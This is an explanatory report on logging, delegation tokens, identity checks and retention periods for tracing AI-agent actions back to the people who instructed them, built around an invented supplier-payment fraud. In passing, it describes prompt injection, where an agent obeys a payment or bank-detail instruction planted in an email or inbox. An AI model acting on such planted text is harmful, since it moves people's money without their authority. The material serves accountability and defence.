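# Logging and data retention for holding AI users accountable

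## What must be shown to hold an AI user to account

Logging is the automatic recording of events on a computer system, such as who signed in, what they asked for, and what the system did and when. Data retention means keeping those records for a set period and then deleting them. Banks, telephone companies and office IT departments have done both for decades. AI services have made the subject contentious again, partly because the records now include whatever people type to a chatbot, which can be very private, and partly because many AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. These systems, called agents, can use software tools to send email, edit files or make payments, often in many steps on a single instruction.

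When someone uses an AI system to do something wrongful or costly, somebody else has to work out what happened and who was responsible. At least three parties are usually involved. The provider runs the AI model and answers requests. The customer, typically a company, buys access and lets its staff, software or clients use the model. The user is the person whose instruction starts the work. An investigator would like all of them to have kept good records, but many providers promise not to, and some sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which they do not store what users send and receive after processing a request.

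### What accountability asks for

Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in political science. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but his definition can apply to anyone. He includes the possibility of consequences because without it, he thinks, the actor is merely handing over information. Publishing information is not enough either, because it does not oblige any particular forum to examine it.

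*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a review of 122 studies of accountability in applications of language models. It names five elements that must all be present: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. It also found that the studies covered enforcement and redress least.

Holding someone to account for their use of an AI system requires an identified person, a known act, a standard that the act broke, and someone able to impose a consequence. Logs help directly in establishing the person and the act. Less obviously, they also affect whether a breach of the standard can be shown. Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve certain payments, but its log has no field for approvals. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that compliance then cannot be determined from the log, however many events it contains.

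Keeping a log does not ensure that anyone has the power to act on it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts held in March 2026. It concludes that audit trails (time-ordered records that let someone reconstruct an action and its origin) are necessary for human oversight but insufficient unless an organisation ties them to real responsibilities.

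### A payments case

In an invented case, a payments clerk tells an AI agent on 2 March to change a supplier's bank details. The agent makes the change, and the company's next payments to that supplier go to the new account. The company discovers the loss on 21 May, 80 days after the instruction. The clerk denies giving it.

The company does not know that the clerk is lying, and the changed account number alone is consistent with several other explanations. Someone else may have used the clerk's computer. A fraudster may have planted an instruction in an email that the agent read while doing other work, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may have misread an innocent request. Or a colleague may have changed the details by hand, without using an AI system.

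Security engineers use the term "non-repudiation" for protection against a false denial. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced on STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation* page, calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on behalf of an individual, performed an action. That wording fits an AI agent fairly well, but tracing the process back to the individual is difficult.

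### The chain of proof

To hold the clerk to account, the company has to establish six things:

1. The action happened.
2. An AI system took it.
3. A given account gave the instruction.
4. A given person controlled that account at the time.
5. The record is unaltered.
6. The record still exists, and the investigator can obtain it.

It is usually easiest to prove that the action happened, since the payment system has its own records. But a log can record too little to help. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent's database call whose entry omits both the query and the data that came back. From such an entry in the payments case, the company could learn that the agent opened the supplier's file on 2 March, but not whether it made the ruinous edit or corrected a postcode. A log can also omit context. An action that a human approved after a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt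 looks very different from one that was never blocked.

Showing that an AI system took the action is hard when the agent works under its user's login, because the ledger holds the same entry whether the clerk or the agent made the change. The company may never think to look for a prompt. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, describes a growing view that agents should act explicitly "on behalf of" a user and stay identifiable as agents, instead of operating as though they were the user. Without that separation, a dishonest employee can also blame the agent for something he did by hand.

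The company must next show which account gave the instruction. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces left on disk by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. It places an agent's actions on a spectrum: the user directly instructed the action, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or its origin cannot be determined. The traces can mislead investigators about that origin. OpenClaw runs scheduled tasks without a new request from anyone. When the main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the handover as a message from the "user", so an investigator who trusted the label would attribute to a human a request that software wrote. If the company cannot link the action to an instruction from the clerk's account,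 the clerk can blame prompt injection or a misreading by the agent, and the company will have no evidence to contradict him.

Even a perfect trace to an account does not show who was using it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for finding the earlier events that bear on an agent's action, explicitly warns that the chains it recovers do not assign responsibility to individuals. Courts have faced the same problem with social media. Welty, in *How Can a Party Show Authorship of a Social Media Post*, describes two steps for many electronic messages. The first is to show that someone captured the message accurately, and the second, which can be harder, is to show who wrote it. In a Massachusetts ruling that FindLaw reproduces, the judges assumed that an Instagram message was properly authenticated, but held that the state had not proved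 beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant wrote or sent it. They cited an earlier case about MySpace messages, in which the testimony showed only that the sender had access to the page. An employer deciding whether to discipline a clerk does not need proof to the criminal standard, but it still needs an answer if the clerk says that half the office knew his password.

Doubt about the integrity of the record casts doubt on everything else the record is used to show. If an administrator could have edited the log without leaving a trace, the clerk can claim that one did. Nian and colleagues call integrity foundational for this reason. Comparing the log with a second record can sometimes help. Gruber and Hilgert note that an action that appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the conversation transcript may be a sign of tampering.

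Last, the record must still exist, and the investigator must be able to get it. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime log files more than 24 hours old, so the entries for 2 March would almost certainly be gone by the end of that week, well before 21 May. Its conversation transcripts last much longer, because deleting a session only renames the file. An investigator who knows this can look for evidence in the transcripts instead. If every copy of a record is gone, the investigator also loses any other links that depended on it, unless a court had already issued a preservation order, which is an instruction to keep records otherwise due for deletion.

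### Who holds the records, and what kind

No single party is likely to have the whole chain. Jenkins and colleagues observe that another actor may control the logs a human supervisor needs. Five parties are likely to hold parts of the chain.

| Holder | What it may have | What that could add in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts and outputs, account and billing details, session times | The wording of the instruction, if the provider stores it |
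| Cloud host, where the customer rents the model through a cloud company | Logs of requests to the model | The company credential that called the model, and when |
| Customer | Staff sign-ins, the agent's tool calls, approvals | The path from the clerk's login to the agent's action |
| User's own device | Local transcripts, files, browser history | A copy of the conversation |
| Outside system acted upon | The change itself and the login behind it | The old and new bank details |

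The outside system's records do not depend on any AI company's retention policy. The ledger will have an entry for the change of bank details even if the provider stored nothing, but it normally will not include the conversation that led to the change.

The data these holders keep can be divided into content, meaning the prompts a user sends and the outputs the model returns, and non-content data, meaning other facts about an account or session. US law has long separated the two for electronic communications, and the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists the non-content items: name, address, session times and durations, length and type of service, network address, and means of payment. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives similar examples in its report on government requests, including email addresses and transaction history. The distinction affects who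 may see the data. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), a subpoena can be enough for US authorities to get non-content data, but they need a warrant or its equivalent to get content, except in emergencies.

Non-content data and content help prove different parts of the case. Non-content data might show that the clerk's account was in an active session, from the office network, at the minute of the change. That is suggestive, but a clerk who uses the agent all day would have such a session anyway. Content could show the instruction itself, but not who typed it. Finding the right account also takes some prior knowledge. OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers in civil cases that it may be unable to identify an account from a name, network address, physical address or phone number alone.

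Keeping records to hold AI users accountable is also surveillance, or can become it, and the records include employees who have done nothing wrong. Jenkins and colleagues point out that measures for tracing errors, such as logging identifiers and preserving selected content, may erode the privacy of the people they cover. For example, a medical agent needs auditing, but its audit trail may contain a patient's most intimate details.

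### Questioning an employee, questioning an agent

If the clerk had asked a junior colleague to change the bank details, the company could ask the colleague about it. She might remember who gave the order, how it was worded, and whether it seemed odd to her. She could lie, but the company can test her account with follow-up questions, and she could lose her job for lying. Her memory of 2 March would also last longer than 80 days without a retention policy.

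*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses the ability to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction as its general test of accountability. It finds that in too many cases people can do none of these with today's AI. Once the stored conversation is gone, a model asked on 21 May what the clerk wanted on 2 March will still produce an answer, but it will have no memory of the request.

Rerunning the request is not conclusive either. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions and got different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a different file. Any written reasoning in the transcript gives only a partial view of how the model reached its choice, and they caution against treating it as fully faithful.

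So at least two people know about an order given to a colleague. Only one may know about an instruction given to an agent, and in the payments case that person is the clerk, who denies it. But people forget, take sides and embellish their stories, while a transcript that survives intact records the clerk's exact words and the time.

### In what sense logs are a precondition

Nian and colleagues write that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", by which they mean that a system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to check conduct and assign responsibility. This evidence can include more than a provider's stored chats, and their own experiments suggest that some of it could come from sources other than logs. They tested a technique that plants statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an investigator can later estimate which agent wrote which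 passage without the usual logs. In the main tests it assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. With every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent. Someone also has to plant the signals beforehand, and they identify a piece of software, not the person using it.

Older kinds of evidence may be better at identifying people. Open Casebook summarises a ruling that lists several ways to tie a message to its sender: the sender admitted writing it, somebody saw him composing it, a phone or internet company's records traced it to a device only he could use, or it contained facts only he knew. The UNC School of Government reports that judges increasingly accept circumstantial evidence of authorship. It describes a case where a first name, an email address, a regularly used network address and personal photographs together linked a defendant to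 an account. Several of these kinds of evidence are records that another company happened to keep.

The claim that accountability depends on logs could therefore mean at least three things. Logs may be necessary, so that nobody can attribute an act to a user without them. They may be merely helpful, so that an investigator could make the case without them, but more slowly or with less certainty. Or they may be replaceable by other evidence. The answer may differ among the six links, and between content and non-content data. Logs are not sufficient on any of these readings, since a log, as Chaturvedi and colleagues put it, "records production without establishing correctness", and somebody still has to judge the conduct and have the power to act on that judgement. In the payments case, the company needs to know what else could connect the clerk to the change if nobody kept the conversation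 of 2 March, and whether that evidence would be enough.

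## Recording what an AI system did and who instructed it

Many agents work under their user's login, as the one in the payments case does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, and calls the result a "black hole for accountability". The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards.

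This happens because an agent that borrows its user's session can work with every system the user can already reach, without anyone having to change those systems. But the borrowed login can hurt honest employees as well as investigators. If a malicious email had steered the agent, the ledger would still show the clerk's name, and he would have to explain a change he knew nothing about.

### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

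Standards engineers favour a credential that identifies both the AI agent and the person it represents. It builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one piece of software limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. The software receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes two ways for one party to use another's rights. When an agent acts for a clerk under impersonation, the token makes the agent indistinguishable from the clerk. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows any service that receives it that the agent represents the clerk.

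In the payments case, delegation would work like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the company's identity system and receives a token that identifies him.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential.
3. The agent sends both to an authorisation server and asks for a token to use at the supplier ledger. The server checks the request against company policy. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" claim, which states that this particular agent may act for him.
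4. The server issues a new token that names the clerk and the agent, limits what the agent may do, and soon expires.
5. The ledger checks the token, makes the change if the token allows it, and writes both names in its log.

The new token can take the form of a JSON Web Token, a short structured text that the issuer normally signs so that the ledger can detect a forgery. Engineers call each item in it a claim. A simplified version for the clerk would be:

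```
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "aud": "supplier-ledger",
  "sub": "clerk-0417",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent-07" },
  "scope": "supplier.bank-details.write"
}
```

The first two lines identify the issuer and the service that may accept the token. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose rights the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The scope limits the agent to editing suppliers' bank details.

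A company can buy software that supports this standard and still get tokens that name the clerk but not the agent. If the agent submits the clerk's token without its own, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even when the agent submits both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties (Jones).

The log should also show what kind of actor took the action, since a name like "payments-agent-07" could belong to an AI system or an ordinary script. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to classify actors or to represent them across different kinds of token. Work on this is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and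 the identity company Okta, propose ways to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September 2026.

None of this helps much when an agent operates a web browser as a person would, clicking through pages in the clerk's signed-in session without requesting a token of its own. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. One proposal, Web Bot Auth, would have agents attach a cryptographic signature to their web requests. A website could then identify the platform running the agent, but not the person who instructed it.

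### A log entry for the payments case

With only two names in the log, the company still wouldn't know what the clerk asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists what a log should record for each use of a tool, including the instruction, the chain of authority and its limits, the inputs and outputs, any policy decision or approval, and links to earlier steps.

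Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose record formats along similar lines. One of their motivating examples is a payment. A traditional log has an event such as "payment executed", but nothing that clearly connects it to what the user wanted or who approved it. Their proposal is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and the May version expired in November 2026. It is a useful model all the same. An entry for the payments case, adapted from their examples with a few additions, could look like this:

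| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | E-2093, 2 March, 10:14:32 |
| Parent task | T-118, "supplier queries", opened by the clerk at 10:09 |
| Instruction | Message 5 in T-118, 10:13: "Change Hartwell's bank details to the ones in this letter" |
| On behalf of | clerk-0417, signed in at 08:56 with a hardware key |
| Acting party | payments-agent-07 (AI agent) |
| Authorisation and scope | Token K-881: may edit suppliers' bank details until 10:28 |
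| Material read during the task | The attached letter; no emails |
| Tool called | Supplier ledger, "change bank details" |
| Inputs | Supplier 3180, new account ending 9026 |
| Approvals | Clerk confirmed on his phone at 10:14:20; no second approver |
| Outcome | Ledger accepted the change; the old account ended 4471 |

The company could use this entry to test most of the possible explanations for the changed account number. If the agent had obeyed a planted instruction, the list of material would include the email containing it, and the clerk's own messages would not include a request for the change. If the agent had misread the clerk, there would be a mismatch between the instruction and the inputs. If a colleague had made the change by hand, the entry would not list an agent as the acting party. The entry is weaker evidence against the claim that somebody else was using the clerk's session,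 although the hardware key and the phone confirmation make that harder to believe.

The approvals field helps determine whether anyone broke a rule. Here it shows that no second employee approved the change. If company policy required a second approval, the company would also have to ask why its system let the change through.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part. The software the clerk types into records his instruction, the agent's software records its actions and handovers, and the ledger records the request it received rather than the agent's account of it. A shared identifier links these records. They argue that an agent that records only itself can produce useful diagnostics but not proof that binds anyone else, so they want the records stored separately from the agent. Their design does not protect against an outside service that refuses to record what happened,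 or an operator who colludes with everyone else involved.

A full entry can also contain a lot of private material. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a widely shared record could hold only a hash of the conversation, a short fingerprint computed from the text, while the text itself stays somewhere with tighter access. This is a sensible precaution, but investigators would still need a surviving copy of the conversation, because a hash can confirm that a copy matches the original but can't be used to reconstruct the text.

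### Evidence on what agents record today

Nian and colleagues turn requirements like these into five properties, and they argue that an audit needs all five to reach a defensible verdict:

- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what happened, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it includes the context, such as retries, approvals and handovers.
- **Policy checkability:** an auditor can decide from the record whether the action broke a rule.
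- **Responsibility attribution:** the chain leads back to whoever was responsible.
- **Evidence integrity:** nobody could have altered the record unnoticed.

The paper gives measures for each of its five properties. For attribution, the main measure is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility. None of the existing approaches it compares covers all five.

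Nian and colleagues' measurements of real systems are less direct than their framework. They draw on an automated scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat security as a precondition for trustworthy records, and infer that projects with these weaknesses are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That seems reasonable, but the scan did not count how many actions the projects log or how many log entries name a human.

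Other results concern whether good records are practical to keep. A system named Aegis inspects each tool call an agent makes before the call runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, tamper-evident record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

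So delay is not a good reason to go without logs, though these tests did not measure the cost of storing and searching them. The Aegis records only partly solved attribution, because they showed which software carried out each action and some context about the session, but not the full chain of delegation behind the action.

Even a very detailed trace can have this gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how clearly 63 public documents about AI agents described the functions that let people control an agent and answer for its actions. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other items, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

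| Function | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring of what the agent did | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge it | 1 |

They conclude that traces mostly serve debugging. For example, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient, which company policy permitted it, or who could retract it. A manager deciding whether to discipline a clerk over the message needs those details, though a programmer reproducing a fault may not.

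One person coded the documents, without a second coder. The counts describe public documents, not the systems behind them, so a company may have approval steps that it has never published. Many documents also described a function in part, including 40 of the 63 for checkpoints. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the gap is probably not just due to vague documents.

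They propose keeping one record of each action, with a fixed identifier, and deriving separate views of it for developers, auditors and the people affected, rather than keeping everything. In the payments case, the supplier who went unpaid has a good claim to know that an agent changed the account, on whose authority, and whom to contact about it, but no claim to read the clerk's other conversations.

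### Where the human's name drops out

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose the clerk instead writes to a general office assistant, which can identify him because he signed in to use it. The assistant sends a specialised finance agent a short summary, such as "update the account for supplier 3180", that leaves out the clerk's name. The finance agent then calls the ledger with its own standing credential. The ledger recognises the credential, accepts the change and logs the finance agent's name. Every security check passes, but the ledger's log doesn't show that the clerk requested the change.

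Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such an action more dangerous than one taken without a valid credential, because it looks legitimate. They also cite a 2026 survey by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

To keep the clerk's name, the finance agent has to exchange the token it receives for a new one, and the authorisation server has to carry the history forward. The names in the new token would then be nested:

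```
"sub": "clerk-0417",
"act": {
  "sub": "finance-agent-03",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant-01" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the call, and each layer inside it records the previous actor. An investigator can therefore trace the request from the ledger back to the clerk. Under the rules in Jones, however, a service such as the ledger must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims when deciding whether to allow a request, and earlier actors are "informational only".

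The nested form is also optional. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over several exchanges. The paper proposes six sets of rules, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it.

Keeping the user's name in the log can create a different problem by implicating someone who did not ask for the action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed down it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment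 service receives a valid credential and pays. A log that recorded only the user's name would point to a person who had asked for a summary.

The record therefore needs to include the limits of authority at every handover, as well as the names. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a separate delegation record that states who assigned the work, who received it, what the recipient could do and until when. Some tokens can also enforce these limits. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes macaroons and Biscuits, tokens whose holders can add restrictions but cannot remove them. If the office assistant had added "read only" to such a token, the finance agent could not have used it to pay anyone.

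Summaries can do as much damage as missing credentials. *SARC* (2026) proposes a design for governing agents in which every entry in the trace must carry attribution data. It warns that when a workflow condenses several agents' work into "the agent decided X", the record no longer shows whether someone delegated the decision or the software reached it by itself. In the payments case, whether the clerk keeps his job would probably depend on that distinction.

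The problem is worst when a chain crosses from one company to another. In April, *AI Identity* (2026) claimed that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, the question of who authorised the final action "has no answer in any production system". It added that no standard ensures that the three organisations' logs agree, or even use compatible formats. In August, Reece's *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (2026) still described the existing mechanisms as designed for one trust domain and a few handovers. The outlook is better inside a single company. South finds that current standards work well where one identity system covers every tool and the user is present while the agent works. So the clerk's employer could fix its own chain today, but the supplier's bank could not follow it.

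### What a signature proves

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a certain key signed something from proof that a human understood and intended the specific result. Cryptography can reliably prove the signature, but even an unbroken chain of signatures cannot prove intent, because the model interprets a general instruction before taking a particular action, and that interpretation leaves no cryptographic trace.

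Having the person sign something more specific can narrow the gap. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's general instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate". When the agent finds a purchase that fits, the user approves that exact purchase by signing a "Cart Mandate". If the clerk had signed a similar approval showing the new account number, he could hardly blame a misreading. But for tasks the user authorises in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase meets the stated conditions, and the evidence of intent is then only as clear as the original instruction.

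Asking for a signature for every action would not work either. South warns that people who get many approval requests start to accept them by reflex, and a reflexive approval is poor evidence of what the person intended. It seems best to save specific approvals for actions that are costly and hard to reverse, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

### From an account to a person

So far the chain ends at an account, "clerk-0417". The company can most easily lose track of the person behind an account by letting several people share the login. If the whole payments team signs in as "accounts-payable", the token will correctly identify the team's login but not the person using it, and the company will have to work out who that was from rotas, office door records and people's memories. A similar problem arises when an agent sits in a group chat, where several people with different permissions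 may instruct it. According to South, no popular protocol supports this. The log would at least have to record who typed each instruction.

API keys cause the same problem on a larger scale. An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends to the provider with each request, and anyone who has the string can use it. If a thousand employees use an app that connects through one key, the provider may see a single customer. Only the customer can identify the employee behind a request, and only if its app recorded who made it. Surapani and colleagues also describe "shadow agents", automations that an organisation never registered and that may run on shared keys. Outside systems then receive only a generic key.

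Theft is worse in one respect, because it produces a complete record that names the wrong person. If a thief takes over the clerk's session and instructs the agent, the log entry will show the clerk's name, the right agent and a valid scope. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes API keys as a primary target of state-sponsored operations, because the keys give lasting and often broad access.

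A partial defence is to tie each token to a cryptographic key that only its rightful holder has. *Delegation Without Trust* notes that a stolen token is then useless elsewhere. The token would still work for a thief who controlled the clerk's own computer. In that case, the company's best evidence may be ordinary details such as the device, network address and time, which could show the clerk's account active in two cities at once.

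The provider of a personal account may never have known who the user was. A fraudster can sign up with a new email address, an invented name and someone else's payment card, and connect through a service that hides his network address. The provider can confirm that the email address works without learning whose it is. If police later obtain the account details, they may get the false information he entered. Software can also register anonymously. South describes a method of connecting agents to tools in which any program can obtain credentials without a link to a real developer or organisation, which leaves no paper trail.

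### Stronger proof of identity

For employees, the first step is single sign-on, where staff use one company account for every service. Each person then has the same identity in every log, and the company can cut off a departing employee's access to all those services at once. Single sign-on doesn't cover personal AI accounts that employees use at work. Anyone who steals an employee's login can also reach every service that employee uses through it, so single sign-on works best with login credentials that are hard to steal.

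A hardware security key is a small device that holds a secret it never reveals. To sign in, the clerk plugs it in and touches it, and it signs a challenge from the website. The signature covers the site's real address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. This makes it much harder for the clerk to blame someone else who knew his password. A colleague could still use his unlocked computer, and malicious software could hijack his session after he signs in. The clerk could also lend someone the key, but he would then have to explain why. Hardware keys seem like good value for a company whose agents can move money, because the company already knows who its employees are and only has to prove which of them was there.

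Providers that serve the public do not have that advantage. They could ask for a passport or driving licence, as banks do, which would deter casual abuse and give investigators a real name to start from. But a determined fraudster can use a stolen document or pay someone else to open an account, and the requirement would shut out honest users who lack the right papers. The check also happens when someone opens the account, so it is weak evidence of who was typing months later. The provider would also hold a database linking legal names to private conversations, which would be a very attractive target for thieves.

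Pseudonymous credentials are meant to avoid that database. A trusted body, such as a bank, checks a person's identity once and issues a digital credential. When the person signs up with an AI provider, their device proves that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof also contains their encrypted identity, which only a designated "opener" can decrypt. Schemes of this kind, known as group signatures, have existed since 1991. Designers can split the opener's key, for instance between a court and a privacy regulator, so that neither can unmask anyone alone.

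The mathematics can enforce who must cooperate to reveal an identity, but not why they do it. If the law allows this only for serious fraud, a later law could add minor or political offences, and the same two bodies could then reveal identities in those cases too. People can also lend or sell their credentials. The technology is also not ready to be added to existing systems. South sees anonymous credentials as a promising way to ease the conflict between privacy and accountability, but considers combining them with current identity standards and regulations a significant challenge.

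Employers can use a simpler version. Jones allows a token to identify a user by pseudonym alone, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain of names with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation. The supplier's bank would see a code, and only the clerk's employer could look up whose it was. This protects employees from outsiders but not from the employer, and it depends on the employer keeping the list that matches codes to people.

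### The case for anonymous use

Some people make a strong case that providers should not collect identities. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, violent partners and their immigration status. Some would not ask if their legal names were attached, and deterring them does not improve accountability because they have done nothing wrong. In a country that punishes dissent, a log that reliably connects questions to people is dangerous even if the provider means well. South acknowledges that the tracing that audits need can also be used to build detailed profiles of people's behaviour across services.

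South Korea's experience suggests that compulsory identification can also achieve less than expected. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted on them. In 2011 hackers stole personal data on about 35 million users of two popular sites, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012 and found no good evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. The comparison is limited because posting in public is different from instructing an AI agent, but it is a reason not to assume that real names will change behaviour.

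Anonymity can also harm people. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI agent has nobody to pursue if the account can't be traced to a person, and a fraudster banned by the provider can return within minutes using a new email address. Agents may also send messages, sign contracts and spend money, which affects people who never agreed to deal with an anonymous party. South recommends that high-security settings never allow anonymous access, but accepts that some settings need no authentication.

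That suggests tying identification to what the AI system can do for the user, rather than requiring it of everyone who uses AI. People could chat anonymously but would have to identify themselves before an agent could make payments for them, as they already do to open a bank account. Anonymous users could still cause harm with text alone, for example by copying a convincing phishing letter or malicious code from a chat and using it elsewhere. Pseudonymous credentials might help, because a provider could recognise and refuse a banned person without learning their name. They would not affect people who run a downloadable model on their own computer, because that requires no account.

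## Choosing how long to keep the records

A log entry that names the clerk, the agent and the new account number is useless if routine deletion removes it before the company starts looking. If the company keeps records longer, more wrongs will come to light while the record still exists, but the company will also hold more conversations, nearly all of them innocent, that somebody could steal or misuse. A company can estimate this tradeoff, at least roughly, instead of picking a round number.

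### A simple model of late discovery

Suppose that half of the wrongs a company discovers come to light within m days. The simplest model of the delay is an exponential distribution, in which a wrong that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing tomorrow as it had on the first day. Half of the wrongs are then still hidden after m days, a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. If the company keeps every record for R days, the share of wrongs it finds in time is:

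```
1 − 2^(−R/m)
```

With a median delay of 60 days and 10,000 AI sessions a day, the trade looks like this:

| Retention period | Wrongs found while the record survives | Sessions in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 300,000 |
| 90 days | 65% | 900,000 |
| 180 days | 88% | 1.8 million |
| 365 days | 99% | 3.65 million |

The number of stored sessions grows steadily with the retention period, while the benefit levels off. Going from 30 to 90 days adds 600,000 sessions and raises the benefit by 35 percentage points. Going from 180 to 365 days adds 1.85 million sessions but raises the benefit by only 11 points, so each extra session adds about a tenth as much.

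In the payments case, a record of the clerk's instruction kept for 30 days is deleted on 1 April, 50 days before anyone looks. A record kept for 90 days lasts until 31 May. The company discovers the loss on 21 May, so it has only ten days to work out that an AI agent was involved, find the right log and copy it. If a company typically needs ten days for this, it should subtract them from R. The 30-day figure then drops from 29 to 21 per cent, but the 90-day figure only from 65 to 60, so a slow investigation does more harm when the retention period is short.

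### How long discovery really takes

The 60-day median is illustrative, and it looks optimistic for fraud by employees. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 13 months for check and payment tampering, which is probably the closest category to the clerk's case, and 14 months for billing schemes. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, and those by owners and executives lasted 23.

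Companies tend to notice computer intrusions sooner. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before detection. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days.

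These medians give very different answers in the same formula:

| Median delay | 30 days kept | 90 days kept | 180 days kept | 365 days kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 77% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 122 days (espionage, North Korean IT workers) | 16% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 12 months (fraud by insiders) | 6% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

Kutscher advises organisations to keep logs for well over the usual 90 days. Google sells log storage, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the second row of the table supports it. To still have the record in 90 per cent of fraud cases, a company would have to keep it for about 3.3 times the median delay, or 40 months.

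Real delays may also have a longer tail than the model's. Some wrongs are obvious and others are well hidden, so once a company has found the obvious ones, the rest take longer to find on average. The fraud survey shows a slightly longer tail. An exponential curve with a 12-month median predicts that 3 per cent of frauds will last more than five years, and ACFE found 5 per cent. Otherwise the curve fits surprisingly well. It predicts that 88 per cent will surface within three years, and the survey found 87. But the survey includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so the true tail is longer by an unknown amount.

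The figures may also exaggerate the problem, because the survey measures from the start of a fraud, and a fraud that continues for a year leaves new records throughout. A company with 90-day logs would lose the beginning of such a scheme but still have its last three months. Short retention is poorly suited to cases like the clerk's fraud, because he needed only one instruction, after which the fraud continued through the company's ordinary payments.

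Short retention periods also do the most harm in the most expensive cases. Frauds discovered within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1.115 million for those lasting over five years. So a company that loses the early records of 5 per cent of its frauds may lose evidence about much more than 5 per cent of the money lost to fraud.

### What providers keep by default

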